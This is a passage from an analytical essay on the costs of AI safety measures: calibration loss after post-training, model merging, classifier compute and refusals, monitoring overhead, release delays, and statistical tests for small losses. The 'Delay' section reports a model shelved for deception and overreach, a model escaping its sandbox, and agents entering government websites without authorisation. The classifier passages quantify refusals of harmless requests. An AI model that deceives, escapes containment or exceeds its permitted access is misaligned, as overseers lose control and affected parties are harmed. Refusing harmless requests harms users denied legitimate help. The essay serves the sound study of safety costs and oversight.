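Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared released models with their versions before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90% confident in every answer but gets only 40% right, its error is 0.50. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they found:

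| Model | Accuracy before → after | Calibration error before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 |

Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, always by less than 2 points, while the calibration error rose at least sevenfold because confidence increased without a matching rise in accuracy. On the science test GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. Someone who checks every answer below 80% confidence would have checked most of them before post-training and few afterwards, though the answers were hardly more reliable.

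These figures cover all of post-training, so they do not show how much of the damage came from safety training. Some of the damage may also be easy to repair. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can use temperature scaling to lower its confidence without changing its answers.

Hu and colleagues instead merge the two versions of a model, much like the weight averaging in the previous section. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mixture with 90% of the weight on the post-trained version scored 51.0% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 50.7% for the post-trained model alone. The mixture's calibration error was also lower, at 0.074 compared with 0.198. On GPQA, a 70% mixture raised accuracy from 29.1% to 33.0% and cut calibration error from 0.320 to 0.065. Picking the best mixture after seeing the scores makes the method look somewhat better than it is, although a default of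 50% also worked well across benchmarks.

As the original model's share of a merge grows, the merged model follows instructions less well and produces more toxic output, while its scores for hazardous knowledge stay about the same. Hu and colleagues therefore advise full safety testing before anyone uses a merged model. They found no mixture less safe than the original model, but that is a low standard if post-training was meant to make the model safer.

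A test with one correct answer also cannot measure variety. Suppose a thousand people ask a model to name a new café. A model that suggests the same good name to all of them would do well with judges who see one answer at a time, but most of those people would want something different. On NoveltyBench, which tests variety, Hu and colleagues found that the post-trained model's answers were useful but repetitive, while the original's were varied but unfocused. Some mixtures of the two did well on both usefulness and variety. But post-training can improve some abilities that depend on representing a range of answers. On SimBench, which asks models to predict how groups of people will respond, it raised the score from 7.7 to 18.2, and merging raised it to 20.4.

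### Extra computation

Some safety measures leave the model unchanged. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, are separate models that check requests and responses for dangerous content. A benchmark run on the main model alone would show no loss, because it would not measure the extra computation the classifiers need or the requests they block.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and, as Anthropic later reported, the computing power needed by 23.7%. A company with a fixed number of chips could then serve about 19% fewer requests. The paper of the same name explains that the 23.7% figure is an estimate based on the average length of 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai. It could be different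 for a customer whose requests are much longer or shorter.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the next version, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and a 40-fold reduction in compute. That reduction can't be applied to the earlier 23.7%, because it is measured against a more compute-intensive classifier that Anthropic built between the two versions. The refusal figures are also not quite comparable, because the earlier one, 0.38 percentage points, is a rise and the new one is a rate. Still, on ten million harmless requests a day, the first would mean 38,000 extra refusals and the second 5,000 refusals. This looks like a real improvement, achieved through better engineering.

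Developers also have to monitor models that they have not released. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Monitoring costs rise with use, so they are more like a multiplier than a one-time fee. Simple detectors check every token, and automated investigators that use more compute examine anything suspicious. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring therefore takes staff time as well as compute, just as asking for help takes the mentor's time in the theorems.

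### Delay

A model can have excellent scores and still be unfit for release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had described as state of the art in software engineering, science and several other areas. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked. Capability benchmarks would not have shown a loss, even though customers could not use the model.

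The delays had started earlier. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after AI agents exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

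How far a developer falls behind depends on whether the delays accumulate. If a single pause sets it back two months, the developer stays two months behind its original schedule. If new requirements add a month to every release, it is ten months behind after ten releases. The August pause could be a one-time loss, while permanent requirements could cause a growing one unless the developer learns to meet them faster.

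This delay should not all be counted as a tax, because an agent that deceives its users or ignores the limits of its task is also a worse product. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that the shift towards safety will have a cost but will be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no cost

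Even when a benchmark measures the ability that safety training weakens, the loss can be too small for the test to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly before safety training, and the trained model scores about the same on another 1,000. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.26 points. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 1.79 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.5 points.

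If the measured loss is 0.5 points, the true change could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3. The result is "not significant", but it does not rule out a loss that many users would notice. If safety training lowered accuracy by 2 points, a comparison of this size would show a significant difference only about one time in five. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point takes about 12,300 questions for each model.

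Many papers do not report such intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study that found 29 of 60 popular benchmarks highly saturated. When the leading models' scores are bunched together, a small difference is weak evidence about their abilities, and adding more questions of the same difficulty may not help.

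Researchers can measure the loss more precisely, without adding questions, by testing both models on the same ones. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong then don't affect the difference between their scores, so only the disagreements add noise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the original model alone gets 45 right and the trained model alone gets 35 right. The loss is 1 point, and its standard error is about √(45 + 35)/1,000, or 0.9 points. The interval is ±1.8 points, half as wide as before.

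| Questions on which the models disagree | Interval with 1,000 questions | Questions needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | ±3.5 points | 12,300 |
| 16% | ±2.5 points | 6,100 |
| 8% | ±1.8 points | 3,100 |
| 4% | ±1.2 points | 1,500 |

If two models with 80% accuracy made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on 32% of questions, and pairing their results question by question would have no benefit. A model usually makes many of the same mistakes before and after light safety training, so pairing should help a lot.

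Jordan asked each question ten times, compared the results item by item, and found that precision depended mainly on the number of different questions, and less on repetition, because the effects varied so much between questions. These intervals also leave out the chance variation between training runs. Measuring that requires training the model more than once, which Tice and colleagues could not afford to do in their pretraining experiments.

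The significance of the classifier result depends on whether both systems were tested on the same requests. According to the website NeuronFeed, the 0.38-point rise in refusals was statistically insignificant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Suppose the model refused 50 of 5,000 harmless requests without the classifiers and 69 of a separate 5,000 with them. The confidence interval for the rise would go from just below zero to about 0.8 points, and the upper end would mean 80,000 extra refusals for every ten million requests. If both systems instead handled the same 5,000 requests, and the classifiers blocked 19 that would otherwise have been answered, the interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. It would then be unreasonable to conclude that the classifiers had no effect.

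### Testing whether a loss is small enough

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption, so a small or noisy experiment is more likely to show no significant loss even when there is one. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and claims the loss is small only if the data rule out anything larger.

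With an acceptable loss of 2 points, the whole 95% interval has to lie above −2:

| Measured change | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Loss of 2 points or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −4.0 to +3.0 | No | No |
| −0.5 | −1.5 to +0.5 | No | Yes |
| −1.0 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the model has almost certainly lost some ability, but the experiment is better evidence that the loss is small than the one in the first row. An equivalence test also limits gains, so the whole interval would have to lie between −2 and +2. This is useful for showing that a change has left an ability unchanged. For an alignment tax, a non-inferiority test is normally enough, since few people would object to a gain.

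The acceptable loss has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, or the developer could choose a number just beyond the end of the interval. Statistics can't determine how much loss is acceptable. A two-point fall in accuracy means a tenth more errors when it starts from 80%, but twice as many when it starts from 98%.

If the two models disagree on 8% of a test's questions and there is no true loss, the developer needs about 1,600 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 2 points, and about 6,300 for the same chance of ruling out a loss of 1 point. A claim about seven abilities requires seven such tests. If the developer has an 80% chance of passing each and the results are independent, it would pass all seven only about 21% of the time, even if safety training had done no harm.

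### What a complete report would contain

A developer who wanted to show that a safety method has a low overall cost would need to report at least the following:

- Scores for the original checkpoint and for a model with the same further training but no safety component. Without the second model, ordinary improvements can hide a loss.
- The safety target, and results at several levels of it, since the last few points of safety may cost far more than the first. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attack attempts in advance and keeping the versions of models and tests unchanged.
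- The change in each important ability, with paired intervals and an acceptable loss chosen beforehand. An average can hide losses like the 6 points that SAVeR² lost in programming.
- Refusals of harmless requests, including requests from specialists, with each refusal counted as a failure to help. A sample of real requests is better for this than prompts from a saturated test.
- Calibration, and variety in tasks that have many good answers.
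- The computation added in training, use and monitoring, together with the staff time, the labels and any delay. Each percentage needs a clear base, because 20% of monitored research and 23.7% of customer traffic are different amounts.
- Important uses that the tests did not cover.

Few research groups have the resources to do all of this, and they don't need to for a narrower claim. One well-designed test is enough to show that a method lowered accuracy in school mathematics by less than 2 points.
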